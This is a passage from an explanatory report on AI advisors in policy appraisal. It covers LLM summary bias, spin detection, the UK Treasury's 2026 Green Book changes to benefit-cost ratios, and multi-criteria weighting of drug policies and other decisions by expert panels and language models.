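The instructions may have made coverage worse. The prompt required the limitations of the evidence, but it also required a single paragraph that formed a coherent conclusion "rather than just enumerating information". A summary-of-findings table does enumerate information, with one row per outcome. An advisor filling in the table could still get a row wrong, but readers would see any row it left empty. Jung and colleagues didn't test that format.

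### Broader wording and larger effects

In *Generalization Bias in Large Language Model Summarization of Scientific Research*, Peters and Chin-Yee (2025) compared the original texts with 4,900 summaries by ten models, including GPT-4o, GPT-4.5, DeepSeek, Llama 3.3 70B and Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Most of the models stated results more broadly than the texts did, even when the prompt asked for accuracy. DeepSeek, GPT-4o and Llama did so in 26% to 73% of cases.

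One objection is that this measures wording rather than exaggerated effects. Changing "the charge reduced injuries" to "the charge reduces injuries" counts as a broader claim, although the number of injuries is the same. Many readers would read both sentences the same way.

The objection is fair, but the tense can matter in policy advice. The first sentence describes what happened in one city, and the second suggests that it would happen elsewhere. A council considering a similar charge needs to know which claim the evidence supports. Still, the study doesn't show that models make effects look larger, and SciConBench is better evidence that they misreport outcomes.

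### Outcomes missing from the studies themselves

An advisor can summarise a study faithfully and still mislead if the study leaves out an outcome. Researchers call such distorted reporting "spin", whether or not it is intentional. It includes leaving out an outcome that didn't support the hypothesis, adding one that did, and swapping a trial's main outcome with a secondary one. *Detecting Spin in Clinical Trials with Large Language Models* (Ajdovec, Robnik-Šikonja and Šuster, 2026) reports that audits in different medical fields have found spin in 47% to 71% of the abstracts of trials that failed to confirm their hypothesis.

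Models that rely on abstracts will tend to repeat misleading claims in them. In MedEvidence, one abstract reported that a drug significantly reduced fatigue in people with Parkinson's disease, while the fall in the placebo group was not significant. DeepSeek V3 concluded that fatigue was lower with the drug. But those results were changes from each group's own starting point. When the Cochrane reviewers compared the two groups with each other, they found no difference. None of the models got this question right.

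Ajdovec and colleagues tested whether four small open-weight models (OLMo 7B, Mistral 7B, BioMistral 7B and Llama 3 8B) can help to detect switched outcomes. They gave each model a trial's planned outcome and its reported outcome, and asked whether the two matched. For example, "pain severity and knee range of motion" doesn't match "pain", because the report omits knee movement. "A reduction in depression" matches "GDS scores", because the GDS is a depression scale.

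A majority vote of three models was right on 90% of 2,496 pairs, with an F1 of 0.78. Older, smaller BERT models that other researchers had trained for the task had scored 0.87 to 0.90, though on data that included duplicates.

OLMo often counted a partly reported outcome as complete. Instructing the models to require every component raised OLMo's accuracy from 87% to 89%, but it made Llama miss two-thirds of the true matches. These models are several years behind the current ones, so their scores probably don't show how well an AI advisor could do now.

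The method can be useful for policy even if the scores are out of date. It needs a list of what the researchers planned to measure, which trials usually register in advance. If the city had published its four indicators before the charge began, an advisor could compare them with the final evaluation and report that it left out shop takings. Without such a list, the advisor can only guess what is missing.

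### Policies with surprising effects

People sometimes ask about a policy without supplying any studies, and the model has to answer from what it learned in training. *Thinking Fast, Thinking Wrong* (He, 2026) tested this with 40 policies and social changes whose effects social scientists have measured. Some effects were what most people would expect, such as wider health insurance leading to more use of health care. Others were counter-intuitive. For example, when some day-care centres began fining parents for collecting their children late, more parents came late, apparently because they saw the fine as a price they could pay.

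The models tested were GPT-5.2, GPT-4.1, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Claude Opus 4.6. Each question was asked in five ways, ten times each. The models answered yes-or-no questions correctly 98.7% of the time, but were right only 69% of the time on the 26 questions that asked whether something rose, fell or did not change significantly.

The evidence is weak for his argument that intuition is the main obstacle. On the questions about direction, the models were right 68% of the time when the effect was obvious and 69% of the time when it was counter-intuitive. But reasoning step by step raised accuracy by 27 percentage points on obvious effects and by 14 on counter-intuitive ones. Just eight of the questions about direction had counter-intuitive answers, and the three people who checked the categories agreed only modestly on which effects were surprising.

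The differences between models were much larger. GPT-5.2 got about 94% right on the questions about direction, whether or not the effect was surprising, while GPT-4.1 got 52% overall and 43% on the surprising ones. Opus 4.6 got 62%. So at least one model had largely overcome the problem by May 2026, when He ran the tests.

Accuracy on the questions about direction fell from 72% to 34% when the prompt included a false claim that analysts agreed the policy had no effect. Telling the model that it was an experienced econometrician lowered accuracy to 53%, and most of the resulting errors were answers of "no significant change". If a councillor mentions that "most experts think the charge did nothing", the model could therefore report that opinion as a finding.

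Giving the model the measured results should make this less likely, since it would no longer have to rely on memory. In MedEvidence, DeepSeek V3's accuracy fell from 62% to 32% when the researchers took the studies away.

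## The UK Treasury's move away from a single benefit-cost ratio

An advisor with an accurate figure for every outcome still has to decide whether to combine them. Governments often combine outcomes by giving each one a monetary value, then dividing the total benefits by the costs. British officials follow the Treasury's Green Book when they appraise policies, and in February 2026 the Treasury told them not to base decisions on this benefit-cost ratio alone.

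The Green Book is mainly about appraisal, which means assessing a proposal before the government approves it. Someone who asks whether a policy worked wants an evaluation, which assesses what happened afterwards. The arithmetic is much the same, and under *The Green Book 2026* evaluators should calculate the same summary figures where they can.

### From many outcomes to one ratio

A cost-benefit appraisal has five main steps:

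1. Officials list what the proposal would change for people in the UK, compared with carrying on as now.
2. They price each change. If it has no market price, they can infer one from behaviour, such as how much more people pay for houses near a park. They can also ask people in surveys what they would pay, which the Treasury considers less reliable.
3. They raise the estimated costs and lower the estimated benefits, because past appraisals have tended to be too optimistic.
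4. They remove inflation and discount later years, since people generally prefer to have benefits sooner. At 3.5% a year, the main rate in the February edition, £1,000 of benefit in year 5 counts as £842.
5. They add up the benefits and the costs. Benefits divided by costs give the benefit-cost ratio (BCR), and benefits minus costs give the net present social value.

The prices serve as weights, although they come from markets and surveys rather than from a panel of experts. According to HM Treasury's *Green Book Review 2025* (2025), transport officials value an hour saved at £16 for commuters and £7 for leisure travellers, so an hour of commuting time counts more than twice as much as an hour of leisure travel.

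### A bus station with a ratio of 0.83

Suppose the fictional city wants to refurbish its bus station. The work would cost £18 million and cause £2 million of disruption to nearby shops, all at the start. The benefits would then last for 30 years, the Treasury's standard appraisal period for refurbished buildings. The carbon price in this example is made up.

| Benefit each year | Amount | Price | Value |
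| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Commuters' time | 40,000 hours | £16 | £640,000 |
| Leisure travellers' time | 20,000 hours | £7 | £140,000 |
| Lower carbon emissions | 480 tonnes | £250 | £120,000 |
| Total | | | £900,000 |

At a 3.5% discount rate, benefits of £900,000 a year for 30 years have a present value of about £16.55 million. With a cost of £20 million, the benefit-cost ratio is 0.83 and the net value is −£3.45 million. An official who required a ratio of at least one would reject the proposal.

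The table leaves out one benefit: passengers would feel safer waiting at night. The city has no reliable price for this, but officials can calculate that it would have to be worth £3.45 million in total, or about £187,000 a year, for the proposal to break even. If the station has 20,000 regular passengers, that is roughly £9 a year each. If each passenger valued it at £15 a year, the benefit-cost ratio would be 1.10.

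The £9 is another switching value. The Treasury suggests that officials calculate one for benefits they can't price, then explain whether past evidence makes the figure likely. It is much easier to judge whether feeling safe is worth more than £9 a year than to say exactly what it is worth.

The same comparison should include harms that have no monetary value. If the builders had to destroy a mural that residents loved, the feeling of safety would have to outweigh the loss of the mural as well as the £3.45 million.

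The ratio also depends on how officials record costs and benefits. If they subtracted the shops' £2 million from the benefits instead of adding it to the costs, the BCR would fall to 0.81. If the city also gave the shops £5 million in grants, and officials counted the money both as a cost to taxpayers and as a benefit to shopkeepers, the BCR would rise from its original value to 0.86. The net value would remain −£3.45 million in both cases.

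The discount rate also affects the ratio. HM Treasury's *PM puts communities first in government investment rules shake up* (2026) reports that the chancellor has cut the headline rate from 3.5% to 3%. The lower rate gives more weight to long-term benefits (University of York, 2026). It would raise the bus station's ratio to 0.88, and each passenger's feeling of safety would need to be worth only about £6 a year.

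### What the 2025 review found

The Treasury announced its review in January 2025, after years of complaints that the Green Book held back investment outside London and the south-east. An earlier review, in 2020, had found that government decisions were often "heavily reliant" on benefit-cost ratios.

Five years later, people who used the system told HM Treasury that this was still true. They complained particularly about rules that a project could get money only if its ratio was above a threshold such as 1 or 2. Because a threshold turns the ratio into a target, officials spend too much time finding more benefits to price, and projects whose benefits are hard to price lose out.

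The review relied largely on what these people said, and it didn't count how many good projects thresholds had blocked. It found no conclusive evidence that the method favoured particular regions, or that ratios were systematically higher in London and the south-east. But the Treasury admitted that it couldn't easily show that there was no bias, because departments published so few business cases, the documents that set out the argument for a project.

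### What officials now report

The February 2026 edition defines value for money as a "balanced judgement". Officials have to consider whether a proposal meets its objectives, its priced and unpriced effects, its impact on public finances, who gains and who loses, and the risks. They should not reject a proposal because its benefit-cost ratio is below some fixed number, and a proposal with a ratio below one may still be good value. They should use the ratio only to compare options with the same objectives, such as two designs for a bus station, and not to choose between a bus station and a hospital.

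If officials can't put a monetary value on an effect, they should try to quantify it, for example by counting the species a project would harm. If they can't quantify it, they should describe it in words.

Reporting gains and losses by group matters a great deal for a policy like the city's congestion charge. Drivers pay the charge to the city, so it would probably count as a transfer, like a tax. Transfers cancel out when officials calculate the net value, because one person gains exactly what another loses. The total could therefore leave out the cost to low-income drivers, which is why the Treasury requires officials to include transfers when they analyse who gains and loses.

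Similarly, the Treasury requires officials who calculate a local figure to show it beside the figure for the whole UK. Otherwise a city could report a gain in jobs that had only moved from the next town.

Officials should put these results in an appraisal summary table, with a row for each option. The options are usually carrying on as now, doing the minimum, the preferred option, and more and less ambitious versions of the preferred option. The table below shows the summary table's five columns as rows, with possible entries for the bus station.

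| Column | What officials enter | Bus station |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Description of the option | How it differs from the others, and why officials prefer it or don't | Full refurbishment with better lighting, preferred because basic repairs would leave passengers waiting in the dark |
| Summary metrics of social value | Net value, BCR and return on public sector cost | −£3.45 million, 0.83 and 0.81 |
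| Unmonetisable costs and benefits | Effects without a price | Passengers feel safer at night, which must be worth about £9 a year each to break even |
| Public sector financial impact | Public spending and income in cash terms, with inflation and without discounting | £18 million for building work |
| Distribution among groups and places | The main gains and losses | Bus passengers gain, and nearby shops lose trade during the work |

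Officials calculate the return on public sector cost by subtracting costs to anyone outside the public sector, here the shops, from the benefits, then dividing the result by what the public sector spends. They should also describe the main uncertainties for each option. For the bus station, the biggest uncertainty might be how many hours passengers would save.

This is a separate report in which the benefit-cost ratio is one entry among several. Officials still recommend an option and explain why, and ministers decide how to weigh the entries against each other.

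The template has no column for the weights behind the recommendation, so an official could call a recommendation "a balanced judgement" without stating the weights. The switching value helps to prevent this by giving a minister a specific assumption to dispute, in this case that passengers would pay £9 a year to feel safer.

### The case for the ratio

A ratio can show that a project is weak even when its description sounds good. If the refurbishment saved little time and its priced benefits were only £200,000 a year, its BCR would be 0.18, and feeling safer would have to be worth about £44 a year to each passenger to justify the cost. Supporters could write "passengers feel safer at night" in the third column for either this version or the better one.

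The Bennett School (2022), a public policy institute in Cambridge, describes cost-benefit analysis as very largely a sifting tool and says officials' results are only advisory. Many projects with good results never go ahead, and a fair number with very poor results do, mainly for political reasons.

Even when a minister ignores a poor result, the analysis can make the choice more visible. Tom Forth describes how a senior official warned a minister in writing that replacing the Pacers, old trains used in northern England, was very poor value for money in the form proposed. The minister had to overrule the advice by letter, so anyone could see that he had done so. He may well have been right, since few passengers are likely to have missed the Pacers after the last one on those routes ran in 2020.

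The method also keeps appraisals consistent. Every department uses the same value for an hour of a commuter's time, so a town can't improve its case by claiming that its own commuters' time is worth more. This consistency is less useful under the new rules, which forbid using ratios to compare proposals with different objectives. But the government still has to divide its budget between railways and hospitals, and without a common measure it will have to rely more on judgement.

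Supporters also value the ratio because it limits special pleading. The OECD's *Cost-Benefit Analysis and the Environment* observes that any fixed calculation reduces the flexibility politicians need to "act politically", which helps explain why they resist it. The Institution of Civil Engineers welcomes the Treasury's broader view of value but warns that it could make decisions more subjective and political.

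### The reply, and the safeguard for low ratios

Critics of the ratio can answer that it is also open to special pleading. A department that needs a BCR of 2 can keep looking for extra benefits to value in money until it reaches that figure, and the bus station's ratio moved between 0.81 and 0.86 depending only on how officials classified a grant. The final figure looks objective, and a minister is unlikely to check the classification.

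Forecasts can also be wrong. The MJ, a local government magazine, cites the Elizabeth Line in London and the Northumberland Line in north-east England, which both attracted far more passengers than forecast. But an opponent of thresholds picked these two successes, and the Treasury has found that appraisals generally overstate benefits. Dropping the ratio wouldn't improve the forecasts, since a minister judging a project without it would rely on the same passenger numbers.

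Some defenders of the ratio think it is blamed for a fault that lies elsewhere. Highways Magazine argues that the main problem the Treasury found was appraisals that did not engage with a project's strategic context, not that cost-benefit analysis was useless. Prospect notes that officials using the Green Book's methods recommended HS2, the high-speed railway that the government later cut back. It adds that those methods have always included more than cost-benefit analysis, so HS2 is poor evidence against the ratio in particular.

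The Treasury still says that proposals with relatively low BCRs "should be subject to rigorous scrutiny" to make sure they are good value. Officials must also test how the preferred option's results change under different assumptions, and calculate its switching values. An option that fails to meet the proposal's objectives can't count as value for money, whatever its BCR.

The text gives no figure for "relatively low", presumably because a number would create a new threshold, though departments might still develop informal ones. For the bus station, rigorous scrutiny would mean asking for evidence that passengers value feeling safer at more than £9 a year, and rejecting the proposal if they probably don't. This seems a better rule than automatically rejecting the proposal at 0.83 or approving it because safety sounds important.

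### Whether decisions have changed

The evidence so far is mostly about documents. HM Treasury's progress report, *Green Book Review 2025* (June 2026), recorded that the new manual was more than 40% shorter and that early users found it easier to apply. Five departments had published 14 business cases between them. Others had published none, even though a June 2025 rule requires departments to publish business cases for major projects within four months of Treasury approval.

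The Treasury expects the new approach to shape decisions on projects such as Northern Powerhouse Rail, a plan for better railways across northern England. But it doesn't name any project that ministers approved or rejected because of the change, and it accepts that new guidance doesn't change decisions on its own.

The change may have only a modest effect. Earlier editions of the Green Book already stated that the BCR was not enough to judge value for money, and the complaints continued. In its 2025 review, the Treasury said that the government did not base decisions solely on BCRs. If that is right, HM Treasury's February 2026 press release *New Green Book...* exaggerated the change by announcing that decisions would "no longer" rest solely on such figures.

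The mayor of the Liverpool City Region predicted in the same announcement that the new rules could unlock billions of pounds for the north. Corry (2026) is more cautious in *Shorter, better, fairer, stronger*. He is chief economist at the Future Governance Forum, a think tank that had called for many of the changes, and he welcomes both the reduced role of the BCR and the extra scrutiny for low ratios. But he writes that the effect in practice is "still to be seen", and thinks political will matters more than the rules.

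In an article for the Greater London Authority also called *The Green Book 2026*, Simon Webster describes the new edition as an evolution rather than a departure. London's officials already reported unpriced effects and distribution alongside the priced results, so their basic appraisal framework stays the same. The Authority helped the Treasury with the update, so it is not a neutral observer, but it has no obvious reason to play down the change.

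If ministers approved more projects with low ratios, this would show only that their choices had changed. To find out whether the new choices were better, researchers would have to follow the projects for years and compare the results with what the money could have achieved elsewhere. The published business cases can't settle this, because the publication rule covers projects that the Treasury has approved, so a good proposal that officials dropped early because of its ratio wouldn't be among them. Experiments can test more quickly whether a single number helps officials decide, and researchers have run one in the United States.

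Later reforms will make the effect of the February changes harder to isolate. The cut in the discount rate raises the ratios of long-term projects, so some may now pass an informal threshold they would have failed before. In October 2026, HM Treasury announced new guidance for assessing an area's housing, transport and other projects together. If investment in the north rises over the next few years, any of these changes could be the reason, or the government may simply want to spend more there.

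## Weighing drug policies with multi-criteria analysis

Officials who would rather not put a price on every outcome can use multi-criteria decision analysis (MCDA), which scores outcomes in points, weights the points and adds them up. Rogeberg, Bergsvik and colleagues (2018) used it in *A new approach to formulating and appraising drug policy* to compare ways of controlling alcohol and cannabis. A group of experts chose the criteria, scores and weights.

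The group met for two workshops, in September 2015 and January 2016. David Nutt, a medical researcher, and Lawrence Phillips, a specialist in decision analysis, ran the sessions. Rogeberg and colleagues list 17 participants, 13 of whom attended both workshops. The 17 included professors of pharmacology, addiction and criminology, a psychiatrist, a former chief constable, and people from drug charities.

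### Four regimes and 27 criteria

The group compared four general ways of regulating a drug.

| Regime | Making and selling the drug | Possessing and using it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Absolute prohibition | A crime | A crime |
| Decriminalisation | Illegal | A civil offence, perhaps with a fine or advice to seek treatment |
| State control | Legal, with controls such as special taxes, advertising limits or state-run shops | Legal, with limits on age and place |
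| Free market | Legal under the rules for ordinary consumer goods | Legal, with an age limit |

Participants drew up 27 criteria in seven clusters: health, social effects, politics, the public, crime, economic effects and the cost of the policy. The criteria included medical harm to users, individual liberty, violent crime from illegal markets, tax revenue and the drug industry's influence on government.

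On each criterion, the worst regime scored 0 and the best scored 100, and the group placed the other two in between. A score of 80 means that the improvement from the worst regime to this one is worth four times as much as the improvement from this one to the best. Participants made their own judgements first, then discussed them until they agreed on a score.

The group then weighted the criteria. Each regime's total is a weighted sum, like the city's, and analysts call this an additive model.

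### Swing weights for the city's charge

In swing weighting, analysts set the weights by asking people to imagine that every indicator is at its worst plausible level and that they can move just one to its best. The indicator they choose gets 100 points. They then score each of the other moves, or swings, relative to that one.

Suppose residents of the fictional city would choose to reduce road injuries first, so that swing gets 100 points. They think the swing in air quality is worth 80% as much, the swing in costs to low-income drivers 60%, and the swing in shop takings 40%, so these get 80, 60 and 40 points. Dividing each by the total of 280 gives the weights.

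| Indicator | Importance of the swing | Weight | Score | Weight × score |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Road injuries | 100 | 0.36 | +0.4 | +0.143 |
| Air quality | 80 | 0.29 | +0.6 | +0.171 |
| Cost to low-income drivers | 60 | 0.21 | −0.7 | −0.150 |
| Small-shop takings | 40 | 0.14 | −0.5 | −0.071 |
| Total | 280 | 1.00 | | +0.09 |

With these weights, the charge was a modest success. The total would turn negative if residents rated the swing in driver costs above about 97 instead of 60, or the swing in shop takings above 92 instead of 40.

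Residents are judging only how much the plausible range of change matters, such as a 10% fall in shop takings at worst, not how important shops are in general.

### What the panel concluded

State control ranked first for both drugs. The group scored alcohol at both workshops and didn't refer to the earlier scores the second time.

| Regime for alcohol | First workshop | Second workshop |
| --- | --- | --- |
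| State control | 77 | 76 |
| Decriminalisation | 55 | 51 |
| Free market | 35 | 43 |
| Absolute prohibition | 40 | 41 |

The result for alcohol is mixed. Participants expected prohibition to reduce drinking, so it scored better than state control on medical harm to users, harm to other people and public costs such as health care. It also scored better on industry influence. State control still scored 35 points higher overall. About three-quarters of that lead came from four criteria: not criminalizing users, raising tax revenue, avoiding a criminal industry and keeping communities together.

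For cannabis, the free market came second and prohibition last. Industry influence was the only criterion on which prohibition beat state control.

Rogeberg and colleagues then tested how far the weights would have to change before another regime came first. For alcohol, prohibition would win if health had almost three times its original weight. The free market would win if crime had four times its original weight or costs had six times theirs. For cannabis, the free market would win if crime had four times its original weight or costs had 15 times theirs, and changing the weight of any other cluster did not change the winner. State control also stayed first when they greatly increased the weight of any one of the 27 criteria.

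A reader can conclude from these figures that state control of alcohol is best unless health deserves about three times the weight the panel gave it. A doctor who cares mostly about health learns far more from this conclusion than from the score of 76.

However, the researchers raised the weight of only one criterion or cluster at a time. Someone who cares more than the panel did about both crime and costs might prefer the free market after much smaller increases in weight. Pan and colleagues' interval test covers every admissible set of weights at once, so it would detect this.

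The tests also did not vary the scores, which were mostly forecasts. The group defined each regime by the tools it allows, such as taxes or police searches, without specifying how a government would use them. A participant who pictured well-designed state control and heavy-handed prohibition would score them very differently from one who pictured poorly designed state control and restrained prohibition.

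### When adding up is valid

An additive model requires equal steps on each criterion's scale to have equal value. On the city's scale, moving from −0.7 to −0.5 has to be worth as much as moving from +0.4 to +0.6. If the first move would keep poorer drivers out of debt, it may be worth more, and the analysts should redraw the scale.

The value of a change on one criterion also must not depend on the results for the others. The city example would not meet this condition if many low-income drivers worked in the small shops, because a fall in takings would do more harm when those drivers were also paying the charge. Analysts can check by asking whether people can judge a change in shop takings without knowing what happened to drivers.

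A weighted sum may also never choose a compromise. Suppose three options score 100 and 0, 0 and 100, and 45 and 45 on two criteria. No option beats another on both criteria. But whatever the weights, one of the two extreme options gets at least 50 points and the compromise gets 45. In Boresta and colleagues' emergency-department study, four of the 11 possible set-ups were compromises of this kind. An advisor that looked for good options by trying different weights would never find them, though a manager might prefer one.

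### Methods that can leave two options unranked

Outranking methods compare options in pairs and don't always rank one above the other. The best-known families are ELECTRE and PROMETHEE.

In a simple version of ELECTRE, one option outranks another if it passes two tests:

- **Weight test:** the criteria on which it is at least as good carry enough of the total weight, say 60%.
- **Veto test:** it is not worse on any criterion by more than a set limit, called the veto threshold.

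Injuries and air quality together have 64% of the weight, and the city's charge does better than no charge on both, so it passes the weight test. If the veto threshold for driver costs is 0.6, the charge fails the veto test because it is 0.7 worse than no charge on that indicator. Having no charge doesn't outrank the charge either, because it is better only on indicators with 36% of the weight. ELECTRE therefore leaves the two options unranked, or "incomparable", which is different from ranking them equally.

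The discounted version of the charge scores −0.3 on driver costs. It passes both tests and outranks having no charge.

No improvement in air quality could overcome the veto on the original charge. The veto is still milder than a minimum score, which would rule the charge out completely. The veto also depends on a value judgement, since the original charge would pass with a threshold of 0.8.

ELECTRE's weights work like votes. In this version, an option gets the same 29% for a tiny improvement in air quality as for a huge one. The language models that counted criteria had the same weakness. Analysts would normally ask people for voting weights separately, because swing weights describe trade-offs. The example reuses the swing weights only to keep the numbers the same.

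PROMETHEE takes account of the size of each difference, up to a limit. Analysts choose a function that converts each difference into a preference between 0 and 1. Suppose the preference rises steadily and reaches 1 at a difference of 0.5. The charge's lead of 0.4 on injuries then counts as 0.8, and its lead of 0.6 on air quality counts as 1. Multiplying these by their weights and adding the results gives 0.57 in favour of the charge. Both losses count as 1, which gives 0.36 against it.

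With this function, a score of −1 on driver costs would count no more than a score of −0.5. A very bad score therefore has less influence than in a weighted sum, while an ELECTRE veto would give it more influence. A city worried about ruining its poorest drivers should know this before it picks a method.

When there are at least three options, PROMETHEE calculates how strongly each one beats the others on average and how strongly the others beat it. One version ranks option A above option B only if A does at least as well on both figures. An option with great strengths and great weaknesses can therefore stay unranked against a mediocre one. Another version subtracts the second figure from the first and ranks every option by the result.

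### Who chose the panel

Rogeberg and colleagues call their group a "convenience panel", limited by money and time. One participant, Steve Rolles, helped to design the study and worked for the Transform Drug Policy Foundation, which campaigns for legal regulation of drugs that are now illegal. Rogeberg and colleagues declare this interest. A panel with more police officers or anti-drug campaigners might well have set different weights, though Rolles's interest doesn't make the result wrong.

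Rogeberg and colleagues' best evidence against this worry is that expert groups tend to agree. When European experts reweighted a British ranking of drugs by harm and rescored part of it, their ranking had a correlation of 0.99 with the original. A Canadian group of 19 experts and users of research also favoured state-centred legal regulation. But experts in the same fields may share values as well as knowledge, so a government can't infer from their agreement what parents or drug users would choose. Rogeberg and colleagues also quote the view that scientists have "no more standing than anyone else" on which outcomes should matter most.

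One response is to widen the panel. Ohio State University's *US Drug Policy Does Not Align with Experts' Rankings of Drug Harms* (2026) describes a ranking by 17 experts, three of whom had lived experience of drug use. People who have used drugs know things about harm that a pharmacologist may not, but they were still a small minority of this panel. Of the five drugs the panel ranked most harmful, only heroin was in Schedule I, the strictest legal category in the United States, while four of the five it ranked least harmful were in that category.

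Another option is to separate scoring from weighting, as the Government Analysis Function recommends. Rogeberg and colleagues point to the British committee on radioactive waste, which asked the public about their concerns. Experts turned those concerns into criteria and did the scoring. The committee members then set the weights, after seeing the swing weights that groups such as old people, young people and nuclear activists had produced.

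### Double counting and false precision

In a list of 27 criteria, some are likely to overlap. The panel scored violent crime from illegal markets separately from the existence of a criminal industry, although the two usually rise and fall together. Not every overlap is an error, though. If people drink less, they avoid some illness and the state avoids some hospital bills, and both are real benefits.

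With equal weights, splitting air quality into two pollutants raised the city's total. Swing weighting prevents this only if people notice that the two pollutants overlap. Residents should divide the 80 points between them, which would keep the total at +0.09. If residents instead give each pollutant 80 points, the total rises to +0.21 even though the air hasn't changed.

The scores also look more exact than they are. Between the two workshops, the free market's score for alcohol rose by eight points and overtook prohibition's, although most of the participants were the same. The group had revised the criteria and the definitions of the regimes, which may explain some of the change. Either way, a two-point gap between third and fourth place means very little, while state control's 25-point lead is much more convincing.

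### The dispute over ranking drugs by harm

Similar methods had already caused an argument about drugs. *Toward an Improved Multi-Criteria Drug Harm Assessment Process and Evidence-Based Drug Policies* describes an earlier scheme in which British experts rated drugs from 0 to 3 on physical harm, dependence and social harm. The final figures were averages of several rounds of ratings.

Caulkins, Reuter and Coulson, in *Basing drug scheduling decisions on scientific ranking of harmfulness*, called rankings of drugs by harm "fundamentally flawed, both conceptually and methodologically". They argued that a single measure hides several kinds of harm that have no common scale.

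According to Medical Xpress (2011), Nutt replied that the ranking "ain't perfect but is nevertheless good enough to be useful". He pointed out that the law already puts each drug in a single class, so politicians combine the harms with or without a scale.

Nutt is right that a legal class requires some overall judgement, but this doesn't show that the experts' numbers are the right basis for it. A ranking of drugs also isn't enough to decide what a government should do about them, because banning a very harmful drug may make its harms worse. The 2018 study improves on the rankings in this respect by comparing policies and counting the harms of enforcement. It still adds unlike things together, so the objection about a single scale applies to it too.

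### Whether stated weights are open to challenge

Analysts defend MCDA by saying that anyone can inspect and change the weights. This is a good argument when the alternative is an official who balances the same outcomes privately. The drug-policy paper includes bar charts showing how much each criterion contributed to state control's lead. A reader who thinks tax revenue deserves half the weight it was given can halve its bar and see how much of the lead remains.

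But the bars don't show why a criterion counted for so much. Since the best regime on each criterion always scores 100, the weight has to reflect the size of the improvement. Suppose a reader thinks prohibition would prevent twice as much illness as the panel expected. Prohibition can't score 200, so the reader has to raise the weight on illness, just as they would if they cared more about it. The city's analysts avoid this by fixing their scale in advance, so a new estimate of injuries changes the score but not the weight.

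Rogeberg and colleagues acknowledge that their method mixes facts with values. They suggest first writing down what each regime would probably do, then giving those descriptions to different groups to weigh. An advisor could write the descriptions, and readers could then dispute its forecasts without accepting anyone's priorities.

### Language models in place of experts

Expert panels take a lot of time, so some researchers have used language models to weight the criteria instead. In *LLM-Assisted AHP for Explainable Cyber Range Evaluation* (2025), a single model replaced a large pool of experts and compared ten criteria for judging cyber ranges, which are simulated networks for security training.

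In the analytic hierarchy process (AHP), someone compares the criteria in pairs and rates how much more important one is than the other, from 1 (equal) to 9 (extremely more important). A formula turns the ratings into weights and a consistency ratio, which is zero if the ratings are perfectly consistent. Analysts usually reject ratings with a ratio above 0.1.

Suppose a resident rates injuries as twice as important as air quality, and air quality as twice as important as driver costs. To be consistent, the resident should rate injuries as four times as important as driver costs. If the resident rates injuries as only twice as important as driver costs, the consistency ratio is about 0.05, which is acceptable. If the resident rates driver costs as twice as important as injuries, the ratings are circular and the ratio is 0.43.

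Models often fail this check. In *CritLens*, Wu, Zhou and colleagues (2026) had GPT-5.2 produce 117 sets of comparisons for 20 decisions in areas such as travel, health and finance. Only 67 passed. A repair program then adjusted the ratings until every set passed.

People can be inconsistent too. In *Integrating the Analytic Hierarchy Process with Large Language Models*, Han, Benamara and Zaraté (2026) recruited pairs of law students to set criteria and weights for legal questions, such as how distinctive a trademark is. They had to discard 12 of the 20 sets of annotations as invalid or inconsistent, which left 60 questions.

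They then tested whether the process helped four small, older models answer those questions. GPT-4o-mini got 73.3% right without it. Its accuracy rose to 78.3% when the prompt explained the whole process, and to 81.7% when a coordinating model created a team of specialised agents to carry it out. Two other versions lowered its accuracy. Llama 3, Mistral and Qwen2.5 did worse with every version tested on them, and Mistral fell as low as 36.7%.

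Han and colleagues conclude that their method significantly improves agreement with experts, but only two of the 14 combinations of model and version beat the ordinary prompt. The largest gain is equivalent to about five questions out of 60. The test also compared responses with correct answers, and no such answer exists for how much weight road injuries deserve.

### Agents that talk each other out of their roles

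In the healthcare-operations study, Boresta and colleagues asked whether a team of models could stand in for people with different interests. Besides the emergency-department choices, they studied appointment scheduling at an outpatient clinic. Three agents, all the same small model (Qwen3.5-4B) with different instructions, represented patient access, clinicians' workload and efficient use of the clinic. The agents rated the importance of patients' waiting time, doctors' idle time and doctors' overtime from 1 to 9.

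At first the ratings made sense. When the description of the clinic showed longer waits, all the agents rated waiting as more important. Each agent also gave its own concern more weight than the other two agents did in all 12 combinations of role and clinic conditions.

The agents then had three rounds to revise their ratings. When they saw only each other's numbers, the expected difference clearly remained in three of the 12 combinations and reversed in six. When they also exchanged arguments, it remained in one and reversed in three, and the other eight were unclear. A formula that moved each rating part of the way towards the group's average necessarily kept all 12 differences.

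A simulated panel no longer represents low-income drivers if their agent ends up giving driver costs less weight than the other agents do, even if the panel agrees. A larger model might stick to its assigned role better, but the study didn't test one on this task.

In the emergency-department part of the study, the researchers inferred the criterion weights from the models' choices. For the smaller model, as patient or physician, the plausible weight on waiting time ran from 0 to 1, so the researchers could not narrow it down from the choices. In four of the six combinations of model and role, knowing the waiting times and opening hours did not clearly improve predictions of new choices over knowing only which option came first.

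The larger model gave a more informative result as operations manager. Its estimated weight on waiting time was about 0.645, or 0.662 when the researchers averaged it over simulated repeats. The best set-up changes at 0.658, so one estimate leads to 48 opening hours a week for the minor injuries unit and the other to 56. An advisor should report a near tie, because the two set-ups were almost equally good by the study's own measure.

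### Stable weights and authorised weights

These studies mostly test whether a model's weights are stable, meaning that they are consistent with one another and stay the same when the options are reordered or the model talks with other agents. Unstable weights are unusable. But better models will probably pass such tests, and some leading models already repeat the same choice very consistently on hard medical cases.

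Weights can be stable without anyone having approved them. A model that always put shop takings above road injuries could have a consistency ratio of zero, meaning its comparisons were perfectly consistent. Wu, Zhou and colleagues' *Doc2AHP* (2026) shows how easily a value judgement can enter as a technical step. Its system averages several agents' ratings of the criteria. A "leader" agent can then add instructions, such as that safety should matter significantly more than cost, and an optimiser finds consistent weights that follow them. In a city's budget, that instruction would be a political decision made without a politician.

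Boresta and colleagues propose comparing their weights with those of real patients, doctors or managers, and don't claim that the two match. But even a model that could predict every resident's weights perfectly would have no authority to decide whose weights should prevail.

A council does have the authority to set weights, and it can adopt them by a vote. It could also adopt weights drafted by a model, if councillors could see what they were accepting. The council might change the weights after the next election, so they would be less stable than a model's, but residents would know who was responsible for them.

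The editing tools in *CritLens* make it easier to take responsibility in this way, because users can change the weights and criteria and see how the ranking changes. A procurement manager choosing printers found that the model had left out print-head reliability, and adding it moved the second-placed printer into first. The eight students who tried the system rated the weight controls highly. The study didn't test whether people simply accept the model's starting weights, which would make their approval much less meaningful.

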